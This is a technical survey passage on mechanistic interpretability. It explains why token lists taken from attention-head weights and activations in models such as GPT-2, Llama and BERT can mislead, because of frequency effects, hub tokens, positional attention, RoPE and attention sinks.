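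The optimiser can add to the unevenness. At any position, the gradients for all the unembeddings add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token is correct. Plain gradient descent would therefore not change the average unembedding of an untied model. The Adam optimiser divides each step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients. That size differs between rare and common tokens, so the steps no longer cancel and the average can drift. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies this rescaling as a cause of uneven embeddings and proposes a modified optimiser to reduce the unevenness. Centring the unembeddings removes this shared drift, but not the differences between rare and common tokens.

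An older account of embedding lengths is backwards for GPT-2. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) studied word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, and a translation transformer. It found that rare and popular words occupied different regions of the embedding space, and that more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare. This is less striking than it sounds, because the paper labelled 80% of the vocabulary as rare, so neighbours picked at random would be rare about 80% of the time.

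Gong and colleagues suggested that word2vec seldom updates rare words, so they stay near the origin while popular words move about twice as far. If the same happened in GPT-2, its rare words would have short vectors, but they have long ones. The difference in training probably matters, because word2vec typically updates only a few words at a time, while in a language model with a full softmax every position contributes to the update of every unembedding vector.

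In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked individual tokens' embeddings across training checkpoints of Pythia and SmolLM2, excluding the initial phase. For each token, they measured the embedding's average distance from its mean position. This distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens tended to stay closer to their mean positions than rare ones. In two sizes of EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked words, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1.

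Some of the movement may only reflect vector length, because a longer vector moves further for the same change in angle. But if the embeddings of rare tokens really are less settled, their final positions depend partly on when training happened to stop. The rare fragments in a head's top-token list might then change between two late checkpoints even if the head did the same thing in both.

### Tokens that appear in everyone's list

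Some tokens, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many vectors. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They called an item a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 other items.

Their theory begins with a known problem of high-dimensional spaces. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points can become almost equal. A point slightly closer to the centre than the others then becomes the nearest neighbour of many unrelated points. Nielsen and colleagues call such a point a nuisance hub.

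They show that next-token prediction avoids this cause. Treat $1 - p(t \mid x)$ as the distance between a context $x$ and a token $t$. With a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, the average distance is always $1 - 1/v$, however many dimensions the model has. The variance of the distances is the average of

$$\left(p(t \mid x) - \frac{1}{v}\right)^2$$

over tokens and contexts. Distances become nearly equal only if this variance vanishes, and it vanishes only if the model gives every token the same probability in every context. Trained models don't do that.

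The proof rules out one cause of hubs, but hubs still occur. For each model, Nielsen and colleagues took 50,000 short contexts from each of three text collections. In every case, at least one token was among the ten most probable continuations for more than 10,000 contexts. The biggest hubs were line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and". The number of contexts in which a hub appeared had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with its frequency in the text the model was predicting.

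They regard these hubs as useful because the predictions are often right. On one collection, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. The hubs also depended on the text. Their counts correlated at 0.71 with frequencies in that same collection but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books, so the model wasn't just repeating one fixed list of common words.

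Comparing vocabulary items with one another gave very different hubs. When distance was measured as Euclidean distance between unembeddings, the hubs included long runs of spaces in Pythia and the placeholder "madeupword0000" in OPT. These hubs showed no real correlation with frequency and had little in common with their neighbours, so Nielsen and colleagues consider them a nuisance.

The same thing happened when tokens were ranked by the softmax of a dot product, which gives the same order as the dot product itself. The top hub was the fragment "neighb" in Pythia, "HeaderCode" in Llama, and the numeral "20439" in OPT. One Llama token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for 34,902 vocabulary items.

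A row of the token-pair matrix most resembles this last case, because the vector $e_s W_{OV}$ comes from a vocabulary item rather than a context. Hubs in such a list are therefore more likely to be odd fragments than "the" or "and", and could include a few numerals. The comparison is inexact because $W_{OV}$ can shrink or magnify the directions that produce hubs. Nielsen and colleagues also didn't test attention heads.

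Nielsen and colleagues don't expect nuisance hubs when an attention head in a running model compares a query with the keys in a meaningful text, because the only candidates are the tokens in that text. A QK list compares the query with the whole vocabulary, including placeholders and fragments that may almost never appear in the head's input.

### How models arrange numbers

Numerals could enter a top-token list as a group if their vectors lie close together and away from those of other tokens. Most research on number embeddings looks only at how numerals are arranged relative to each other, so it doesn't show whether they lie away from other tokens.

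In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treated the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 as a sequence and used a Fourier transform to look for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. They found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and older word vectors. A period of 10 means that the embeddings of numerals with the same last digit have something in common.

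The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. To test how much these counts could explain, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. In one run, they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its frequency. The periodic pattern remained almost unchanged, even though the numbers were now unrelated to the words around them.

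But a linear classifier could no longer read the last digit from the embeddings. It scored 85 for a transformer trained on ordinary text and about zero for the one trained on random numbers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, also scored near zero, despite having a stronger periodic pattern than the transformer. Fu and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake the statistics of the training text for structure a model has learned. A run of round numbers like 10, 20, 50 and 100 in a head's list might therefore reflect how common those numbers are.

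The numbers that recur in the numeral list from layer 0 of GPT-2 medium, such as 27 and 29 or 38 and 39, are similar in size rather than in last digit, so shared last digits don't explain the list.

Studies of models' hidden states give some support for grouping numbers by size. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models these states as a helix, with circular components of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a linear component that grows with the number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) finds that hidden states encode both spelling similarity and logarithmic distance. By either measure, recent years should be very close together, because 1990 and 1991 differ by one character and by 0.05% in value. However, the researchers extracted these distances with trained probes, which can find information in a few directions even when the complete vectors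 aren't close to each other.

In some models, the embeddings of numbers may reflect spelling more than value. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) finds that small numbers are irregularly spaced and that decimals with the same leading digits cluster together. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that tokens with similar spellings cluster in both tied and untied models. This clustering would help neighbouring years and spelling variants appear together in a top-token list.

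The nearest thing to evidence that numerals have unusually close neighbours is an experiment by Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. Using a BERT model trained to classify film reviews, they replaced each token in a review with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity and measured how far the embedding moved. Across 500 reviews, the five smallest movements in each came mostly from punctuation marks and numbers. This is consistent with numerals lying close together but doesn't establish it, because punctuation had many more chances to be counted and a short vector moves less than a long one for the same change in angle.

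Together, these measurements make it plausible that similar numerals, such as neighbouring years, enter a top-token list as a group. They give much weaker support for all numerals doing so. No study cited here directly connects the geometry of number tokens with the top-token lists of attention heads. A direct check on GPT-2 would compare the cosines between numerals' unembeddings with the cosines between numerals and other equally common tokens. It would need only the model's weights and a table of token counts.

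## Position in the early layers

Some attention heads attend based on position and hardly use the tokens themselves. A previous-token head, for instance, attends mainly to the position just before the current one, whichever token is there. Such heads are common in the early layers, and a QK list leaves out the positional information they use.

Suppose a head's attention score has two parts, one that depends on distance and varies by 40 points, and one that depends on the tokens and varies by 2. Distance then determines almost entirely where the head attends. $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$ contains only the token part, but sorting it still gives a top 50 that looks as complete as any other head's. The top places reflect smaller effects, such as slight preferences between tokens, embeddings with large norms and token frequency. If the list shows tokens without their scores, a reader can't tell that these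 effects are 20 times weaker than the effect of distance.

Position affects OV lists less, because the token-pair matrix can still show what a previous-token head does with the token it attends to. But the head attends to whatever token comes before the current one, so the highest-scoring pairs in the whole matrix may involve rare fragments that it almost never attends to.

### Six parts of a first-layer score

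In GPT-2's first layer, position and token effects are easy to separate because each head reads only a token embedding plus a position embedding. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* uses this to split the attention score exactly. Let $e_i$ and $p_i$ be the token and position embeddings at position $i$, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the components of their sum, which layer normalisation divides by. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

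$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{c\,e_j^\top + c\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ is the head's QK matrix with the learned weights of layer normalisation merged into it, and $c$ is a vector that comes from the head's query bias. The key bias adds the same amount to every score, so the softmax cancels it.

To see which terms matter, the researchers removed each one in turn and measured how much the attention weights of heads 1 and 7 changed.

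| Term | What it depends on | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i W e_j^\top$ | Current token and attended token | Large |
| $p_i W p_j^\top$ | Current position and attended position | Large |
| $p_i W e_j^\top$ | Current position and attended token | Smaller |
| $e_i W p_j^\top$ | Current token and attended position | Smaller |
| $c\,e_j^\top$ | Attended token only | Large |
| $c\,p_j^\top$ | Attended position only | Large |

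A plain QK list contains only the first of these six terms, and without the division by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$.

For head 7, that term is informative. When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The researchers also tested how well the term identifies pairs of tokens that are often adjacent in OpenWebText. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1 scored 0.40, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 1 gives its highest scores to pairs of identical tokens, which is of little use for joining the pieces of a word.

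The two pure position terms favour nearby tokens in both heads. The term $c\,p_j^\top$ rises steadily with $j$, and since a head cannot attend to later tokens, the nearest positions get the highest scores. The term $p_i W p_j^\top$ goes up and down in waves but is also high near the current position. After the softmax, the waves almost disappear and nearly all the weight falls on the last few tokens.

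The researchers checked this prediction by running GPT-2 on OpenWebText and averaging the attention from position 500. Head 7 behaved as predicted. Head 1 attended mostly to position 500 itself because its token-token term is so strong, ranging from about −50 to 100, while its position-position term ranges only from about −40 to 0. GPT-2 divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so a difference of 40 changes the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 150, and a difference of 100 by a factor of more than 250,000. A QK list of tokens paired with themselves would therefore describe head 1 well. A list for head 7 would show which word pieces it joins, but not that it attends only to nearby ones.

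The two heads' preference for rare tokens comes from the term $c\,e_j^\top/\sigma_j$, whose rank correlation with token count is −0.68 for head 7 and −0.31 for head 1. Layer normalisation has evened out the embeddings' lengths, so the frequency information must lie in their directions. The plain product $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$ doesn't show this preference because it leaves out the query bias.

This exact split covers only the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, and it depends on position embeddings that the model adds to its input. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 don't have these embeddings or the bias terms that produce $c$.

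### Attention to the first token

Many heads attend heavily to the first token of a text. In GPT-2's first layer, this follows from the division by $\sigma_j$. The first position's embedding has a far higher variance than the others, so $\sigma_j$ is large there. The first position's score is negative before the division, so a larger $\sigma_j$ raises it toward zero. For example, a raw score of −6 stays at −6 when divided by 1 but rises to −2 when divided by 3.

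All the heads in the layer read the same normalised vectors, so the effect can occur in any of them. The division in the normalisation also shrinks the first token's own embedding, so it matters less which token comes first. In a long text the effect can fade, because the scores of nearby tokens keep rising with position and eventually exceed the first token's. By position 500, the position terms of heads 1 and 7 give the first token little weight.

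A head that attends to the first token may be writing very little. The same paper cites a measurement in GPT-2 medium, where the value vector for the start-of-text marker (the vector the head passes on when it attends there) is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

Models without position embeddings also develop this habit, but by a different route. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced it in Llama models. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every later position gets a weighted average of several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. If every value vector has length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with some common direction, the expected squared length of the output is

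$$\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2)\sum_i A_i^2$$

where $A_i$ are the attention weights. The sum equals 1 at the first position and is smaller wherever the head spreads its attention. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length of the attention output was 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at token index 64. The feed-forward layers, which follow each attention layer and process each position separately, then amplify this difference. Within two blocks, the vector at the first position is very long and points in almost the same direction whatever the text, so later heads can pick it out.

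This vector is still incomplete in the first two layers. Peng and colleagues counted how many heads give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention, and averaged the counts over different ranges of layers. Calculating from those averages, about 37% of heads in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1 pass the threshold when Llama-3.1-8B's input begins with its normal start marker. Without the marker, almost none do. From layer 2 onwards, about 95% pass with or without it.

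In Llama, this behaviour depends on a token in the first two layers and on position in the rest. A QK list for layer 0 or 1 could therefore correctly have the start marker at the top. In later layers, heads respond to a vector that the feed-forward layers have written, which a list made from embeddings can't show. Mistral-7B is different, because removing its start marker cuts the share of heads that behave this way across all layers from 87% to 2%.

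Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for first-token heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at ten points in each model's training. Layers 0 and 1 never had any, although such heads made up 52% to 81% of all heads by the end of training. Xu attributes their absence from these layers to the architecture. That may be right for these models, and it fits the results for Llama without a marker, since Pythia doesn't use one either. But it doesn't hold for transformers in general, because GPT-2's position embeddings and Llama's marker both draw attention to the first position in the earliest layers.

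### Heads that average the last fifty tokens

GPT-2 small also has first-layer heads whose position preference is broad. For a fixed current token, you can write the attention to position $j$ approximately as

$$A_j = \frac{P_j\,f_j}{\sum_k P_k\,f_k}$$

where $P_j$ depends on the position and $f_j$ on the token there. (Layer normalisation mixes the two slightly.) Six of the twelve heads, numbers 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, have nearly the same $P_j$. It falls off exponentially over about 50 tokens. Together these heads write roughly a running average of what each recent token contributes, which records the words that have occurred but very little about their order.

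The heads differ in $f_j$. Heads 6 and 9 have very similar position patterns, but head 6 favours keywords while head 9 treats most tokens fairly evenly. Head 8 favours function words, so a top-token list filled with "the" and "of" would reflect a real preference. The same list for head 9 would mean much less, because the differences between its scores are small. Only the spread of the scores would distinguish the two lists.

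Among the other heads, heads 3, 4 and 7 attend to about the last five tokens and join pieces of words, while heads 1 and 5 attend to earlier copies of the current token. The function of head 11 is unclear. These groups agree only partly with the scores for adjacent pairs. They match on heads 1 and 7, but heads 6 and 11 scored higher on that test than heads 3 and 4.

Neurons in the first feed-forward layer use the running average to detect the type of text, such as Spanish or religious writing. You can predict from the weights which tokens should activate such a neuron, by combining what the six heads write for each token with the neuron's input weights. For one neuron, the tokens with the largest positive contributions include 1917, 1918, 1942, 1943, 1944 and "Sherman", the name of an American Civil War general. The list is nearly all years, and it probably reflects a real response to writing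 about wars.

The predictions are approximate. They assume that the current token is "the" and that the denominator above is about the same for every text. On sample texts, they were usually right about whether a neuron would activate, but the predicted values were often off by about 0.5.

### How later heads find the previous token

In the first layer, a head can get a token's position from its position embedding. Heads in later layers can also get it from other sources. Replacing GPT-2 small's position embeddings with their averages over blocks of ten positions gives every position in a block the same embedding, but barely changes the model's output. The model can still repeat two words in the right order with over 99% confidence. Performance breaks down only when the blocks reach about 50 to 100 positions.

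Three of the model's main previous-token heads (head 2 in layer 2, head 3 in layer 3 and head 11 in layer 4) also keep almost the same attention patterns. They can do so because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore averages over two tokens at the second position, three at the third, and so on. The result depends on the position, and early layers write it into the running vector, where later heads can use it.

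An intervention supports this account. Blocking attention from every fifth position to the position just before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the pattern of head 11 in layer 4, even though the position embeddings are intact.

Head 2 in layer 2 finds the previous token indirectly. Its scores rise with position, so the current position would normally score highest among those it can attend to. But the head gives a low score to tokens that match the current token, which leaves the previous position with the highest score. In a QK list for such a head, the informative pairs would probably be at the very bottom, where tokens are paired with themselves. Dar and colleagues left pairs of identical tokens out of some of their lists.

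Head 11 in layer 4 works more directly and precisely, by raising the score of the previous position. It relies on information from the earlier previous-token heads. Averaging the position information in the running vector just before layer 4 hardly affects head 11, while averaging it just before layer 2 badly damages head 2 in that layer. A token's embedding contains no information about which token came before it, so a list made from embeddings and head 11's QK matrix can't show what the head does.

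The head's function is easy to confirm in other ways. In a task where GPT-2 had to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model gave "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". Redirecting head 11's attention and doubling its output made "pirate" the most likely next word, at 65%.

Few heads are as purely position-based as head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. On average over many texts, 69 of the model's 144 heads attend most to the previous position. For head 11 in layer 4, the next-highest distance gets only 1% as much attention as the previous position. For head 3 in layer 3, it gets 33%, which leaves much more room for tokens to influence attention.

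### Rotary position embedding

Most recent models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It rotates each query and key vector by angles proportional to its position, so that their dot product depends on the offset, the distance between the two positions. The QK matrix is a product of query weights and key weights, $W_Q W_K^\top$. RoPE puts a rotation between them:

$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = W_Q\,R_\Delta\,W_K^\top$$

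Each offset $\Delta$ has its own QK matrix. A list made from the plain product describes offset zero, where a token attends to itself, and may be wrong for any other offset.

In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that concentrate attention at a fixed offset in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each model on 500 long texts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and selected heads that gave an average of at least 10% of their attention to one offset between 0 and 4. That is about 65 times as much as even attention would give, but a selected head could still send 90% of its attention elsewhere. They then replaced the texts with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Most of the heads kept more than half of their attention at the preferred offset, and many gave it more than before.

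The explanation lies in the queries and keys before rotation. In these heads, either the queries or the keys (or both) point in nearly the same direction whatever the token. On average across the selected heads in each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the squared size of at least one of the two sets. If both sets are nearly constant, the score reduces to

$$s(\Delta) = \sum_l A_l \cos(\theta_l\,\Delta + \varphi_l)$$

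where $\theta_l$ are RoPE's fixed rotation speeds, and the sizes $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ hardly depend on the tokens. The waves add up at the preferred offset and partly cancel elsewhere.

In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues traced the constant direction to a component that all token embeddings share. Shared directions of this sort also distort other lists, but here the head uses it. The softmax would cancel the constant term $\bar e W_{QK}\,\bar e^\top$ without rotation, but rotation makes the term change with the offset, so it can control the head's attention almost alone. The list then ranks tokens only by the small differences that remain between them.

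If the queries are nearly constant but the keys vary, every row of the QK list ranks the key tokens in nearly the same order, so a few key tokens can recur with many different query tokens.

Two other papers offer ways to spot such heads. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) compares the sizes of two parts of the QK matrix, the part that changes with the offset and the part that doesn't. If the ratio is zero, the head's scores can't depend on the offset for any text. A high ratio shows only that the head could use position, because the vectors it reads may not contain the directions involved. The measure needs no text, so it is an easy way to check for a possible position effect before trusting a QK list.

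You have to run the model to find out whether a head uses position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) calls a head positional on a given input if its scores depend only on where each token is, and symbolic if they depend only on the token's key vector. A head with no position encoding is always symbolic. A RoPE head acts positionally on any input whose keys are all the same, and Cheng and colleagues found nearly this situation. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) distinguishes the two by shuffling the tokens. A positional head's attention stays at the same positions, while a symbolic head's attention moves with the tokens.

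The shuffling test is easiest to interpret in the first layer, because in later layers a shuffle also changes the output of earlier heads. It would be a good test for the list of numerals from head 9 in layer 0 of GPT-2 medium. If the head still attended to the same positions after the tokens were shuffled, the numerals would probably reflect left-over preferences rather than the head's function.

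### Position and tokens in the same head

A head can also use position for one job and tokens for another. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces that each respond to a single input direction. They then calculated how strongly each query piece interacts with each key piece at every offset, with the RoPE rotation included.

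In the second layer, the strongest pair of query and key pieces produces attention to the previous token and other recent ones. The query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, so they carry almost no information about which token is there. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had it, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

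Even the head that attends most to the previous token gives it only about 60% of its attention. Some of the rest comes from the same query piece interacting with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". This second key piece matters on 16% of tokens and has its strongest effect at longer offsets. A list of commas and common words could therefore be correct for this head, even though it is mainly a previous-token head. A list computed at offset zero might miss this preference, and a list for any single head would show only part of the previous-token attention that several heads produce together.

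Some heads compute a position that isn't given in the input. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count characters, but its input consists of tokens that aren't labelled with their lengths.

Heads in layer 0 do most of the character counting. Each head attends only to the line break for some number of tokens after it, then spreads its attention over the recent tokens. Different heads switch at different distances. When a head attends to the line break, it writes a count of about four characters for each token before its switching point. When it no longer attends to the line break at all, it writes a larger count. It also adjusts the count up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Five layer 0 heads together predict the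 character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

A QK list might show that the line break is important for these heads, but not the switching distance that makes them useful. An OV list would be even harder to interpret, because the heads write a count rather than a preference for certain next words. Sorting source tokens by their effect on the count would partly sort them by length. Short tokens tend to be common, so the result could easily look like a frequency effect.

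In a later step, other heads compare the current count with the width of the previous line. They attend to the last line break when the count is slightly below that width. The model computes the width from the text, so it isn't in the line break's embedding, and a token list can't show this comparison either.

A strange token in a head's list can have a sensible explanation. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record code changes, where a line count might reasonably start. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew the heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

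### Why early-layer lists are hard to read

Lists from early layers are less likely to show a recognisable pattern than those from middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to look for patterns in the OV lists of every head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. They found one in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers.

Position-based attention can't fully explain the low figures in early layers, because the lists came from the token-pair matrix $M$, which doesn't involve the QK matrix. For example, a previous-token head that copied the token it read would still have a readable $M$. Position could still matter for heads that write information about position, such as a character count, and Elhelo and Geva accept that their method would probably miss such features.

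Another suggested reason is that early layers may not yet work in the output vocabulary, and may instead prepare information for later layers. If so, comparing an early head's output with the unembeddings is the wrong way to interpret it. This explanation fits the previous-token heads, whose output helps later heads copy text, and the counting heads in Claude.

GPT-2's contextual heads offer more direct support. Their token lists become readable when their output is combined with the input weights of first-layer neurons, which receive that output, instead of with the unembeddings. The lists then have clear themes such as British spelling or war, although some of the neurons remain hard to interpret.

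The same explanation doesn't apply to the last layers, which are closest to the output and should be the easiest to read in its vocabulary. Heads there may make broad adjustments, such as slightly raising the scores of all common words. This would produce lists without a clear theme, but Elhelo and Geva didn't test it.

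## Lists gathered from running text

To make a list from running text, you run the model over a large collection of text, note which earlier token the head attends to most at each position, and count the pairs. The counts depend partly on how often the two tokens in each pair appear together in the text.

If a head always attends to the previous token, it attends from "the" to "of" whenever "of the" occurs, so its count for the pair equals the number of times the phrase occurs. Its top list therefore consists of the most common two-token sequences in the text. In *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, Manning and Schütze (1999) counted adjacent words in about 14 million words of New York Times newswire. "Of the" came first with 80,871 occurrences and "in the" second with 58,841. Nearly all of the top 20 were pairs of function words. Someone who saw that list presented as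 a head's top tokens could easily conclude that the head handles prepositions.

Filtering by part of speech improves the newspaper list by bringing up phrases like "United States" and "Los Angeles". It would barely improve a head's list, which would still contain the most common phrases in the text. It would also remove function words from the lists of heads that actually respond to them.

Grammar scores have the same weakness. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured how much of each GPT-2 small head's attention links words that stand in a direct grammatical relation. The highest score, 0.42, went to head 11 in layer 4, the very precise previous-token head. But adjacent words in their Wikipedia sentences stand in such a relation 42% of the time, so a head that always attended to the previous word would get the same score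 without tracking grammar. The rate falls to 7% at a distance of five tokens and 2% at ten, so any head that attends to nearby tokens has an advantage.

### Observed and expected counts

A better list divides each count by the count you would expect if only distance mattered. Let $N_\Delta(s,t)$ be the number of times token $s$ occurs $\Delta$ places before token $t$, and let $f(\Delta)$ be the share of all positions at which the head attends most to the token $\Delta$ places back. The expected count is

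$$E(s,t) = \sum_\Delta f(\Delta)\,N_\Delta(s,t)$$

For a head that always attends to the previous token, $f(1) = 1$ and the observed count equals the expected count for every pair, so all the ratios are 1 and the misleading list disappears.

A hypothetical head might attend most to the previous token at 20% of positions and to the token ten places back at 5%.

| Pair | Occurrences | Expected | Observed | Ratio | Ratio after adding 1 to both counts |
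|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "of" + "the" | 30,000, adjacent | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "sap" + "iens" | 15, adjacent | 3 | 12 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Two rare tokens | 2, ten places apart | 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 2.73 |

By raw count, "of the" is 500 times as important as "sapiens". The ratio corrects this but ranks the pair of rare tokens first, based on only two events. If only distance mattered, the head would still have a 1 in 400 chance of choosing that pair both times, so about 250 of 100,000 such pairs would reach a ratio of 20 by luck. Under the same assumption, the chance of 12 or more hits out of 15 for "sapiens" is about one in a million. Requiring a minimum count of five removes the rare pair, and adding 1 to both counts moves it below "sapiens".

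The ratio also can't exceed $1/f(\Delta)$, because a head can't select a pair more often than the pair occurs. This limit is 5 for adjacent tokens here and 20 for tokens ten places apart. Sorting by ratio therefore favours pairs at distances the head rarely uses, unless you compare pairs only with others at the same distance.

Linguists have long used a similar ratio to measure word associations. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if they were independent, and it has the same bias towards rare words. In an example from the textbook chapter *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, "information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times and have a ratio of 1.07. "Cherry" and "pie" occur together 442 times and have a ratio of about 21, while "strawberry" and "sugar" occur together 19 times and have a ratio of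 about 46. The chapter suggests adding a constant, commonly between 0.1 and 3, to every count, or raising the counts of context words to the power 0.75, which makes rare words look less rare.

Independence is the wrong expectation for scoring an attention head's token pairs. "New" and "York" occur together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict, so the pair would get a high score even for a head that always attends to the previous token. The distance-based expectation is calculated from the pairs in the text, so a pair doesn't score high just because its words often occur together in English.

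A pair can still have a high ratio because of only one of its tokens. If the head selects "sap" about four times as often as expected whichever token follows it, the high ratio for "sap" and "iens" is due to "sap" alone, perhaps because "sap" is rare.

### Tokens tied to positions

Some tokens nearly always occur in the same places. In numbered lists, "1", "2" and "3" come at the start of a line. Documents often open with a date or "The". A head that attends to the starts of lines will therefore have numerals in its top-token list, as will a head that attends to numerals themselves. The distance-based expectation doesn't distinguish the two heads, because it accounts for how far back a token is but not for its position in a line or document.

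BERT's input format ties some tokens especially closely to position. The start marker is always the first token, and a separator always follows a paragraph. *What Does BERT Look At?* reports that early heads often attended to the start marker and middle heads to the separator. These attention patterns alone can't show whether the heads were responding to the tokens themselves or to their positions.

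Vig and Belinkov tried to measure dependence on position directly. They averaged a head's attention between each pair of positions over many sentences, then measured how far its attention in individual sentences departed from that average. On a scale from 0 to 1, head 11 in layer 4 scored 0.004, so its attention hardly changed with the text. But if the same token fills the same place in every text, a head that responds to that token will also look position-based. They avoided the worst case by leaving out attention to the first token, which took 57% of the total on average.

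A less drastic check is to look at the same token in other places. Suppose a head gives, on average, 0.30 of its attention to "2" at the start of a line, 0.28 to other tokens there, and 0.03 to "2" in the middle of a sentence. If the distances from the attending token are similar in all three cases, the head responds to the start of the line, and the numerals in its list are incidental. The check doesn't work for a token that occurs in only one kind of place.

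It is also less clear-cut in later layers, where a token's vector may itself hold information about position. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compared the vectors of different occurrences of the same word. In a language model, information about the word's position decreased from layer to layer. In a translation model, the vectors for "it" were still noticeably arranged by position in the last layer.

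### How much an attended token contributes

A head can attend heavily to a token that contributes almost nothing to its output. The output is a sum of vectors $\alpha_{ij} f_j$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ and $f_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to $j$. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of $\alpha_{ij} f_j$ instead of $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

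They applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. For the separator, attention and the length of $f_j$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to take the shortest vectors from it. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The markers and punctuation that dominate a list of BERT's attention therefore contribute much less than the list suggests.

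In the same measurements, the length of $f_j$ was strongly related to token frequency. Averaged over all heads, it had a correlation of 0.75 with the token's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word, while attention had a correlation of only 0.06. Without markers, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Weighting attention by length in BERT therefore moves common words down the list and rare words up. The weighted list better reflects what the heads move, but if it is full of rare words, the cause may still be a general preference for rare words rather than anything particular to one head.

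Voita and colleagues found some support for that preference for rare tokens in other models. They stopped other tokens from attending to a chosen token in one layer, then measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. In the language and translation models, rare tokens generally had more influence than common ones. The most extreme influence disappeared when they trained the models with 10% of input tokens replaced at random, so they suspect overfitting caused it. In a model trained to fill in masked words, as BERT is, rare tokens were not the most influential in the lower layers.

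Length alone misses the direction of the vectors. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, although both would rank high. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add a cosine:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{|f_j|}{|o_i|}\,\cos(f_j, o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, either of one head or of the whole attention layer. The tokens' contributions to $o_i$ add up to 1, and a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution.

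To test the measure, they ranked tokens in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Removing the tokens with the largest contributions (ignoring sign) did the most damage, followed by those ranked by attention multiplied by length, then those ranked by attention alone. Adding the cosine improved the ranking most. The main test excluded attention sinks, so the measure's advantage doesn't depend on them.

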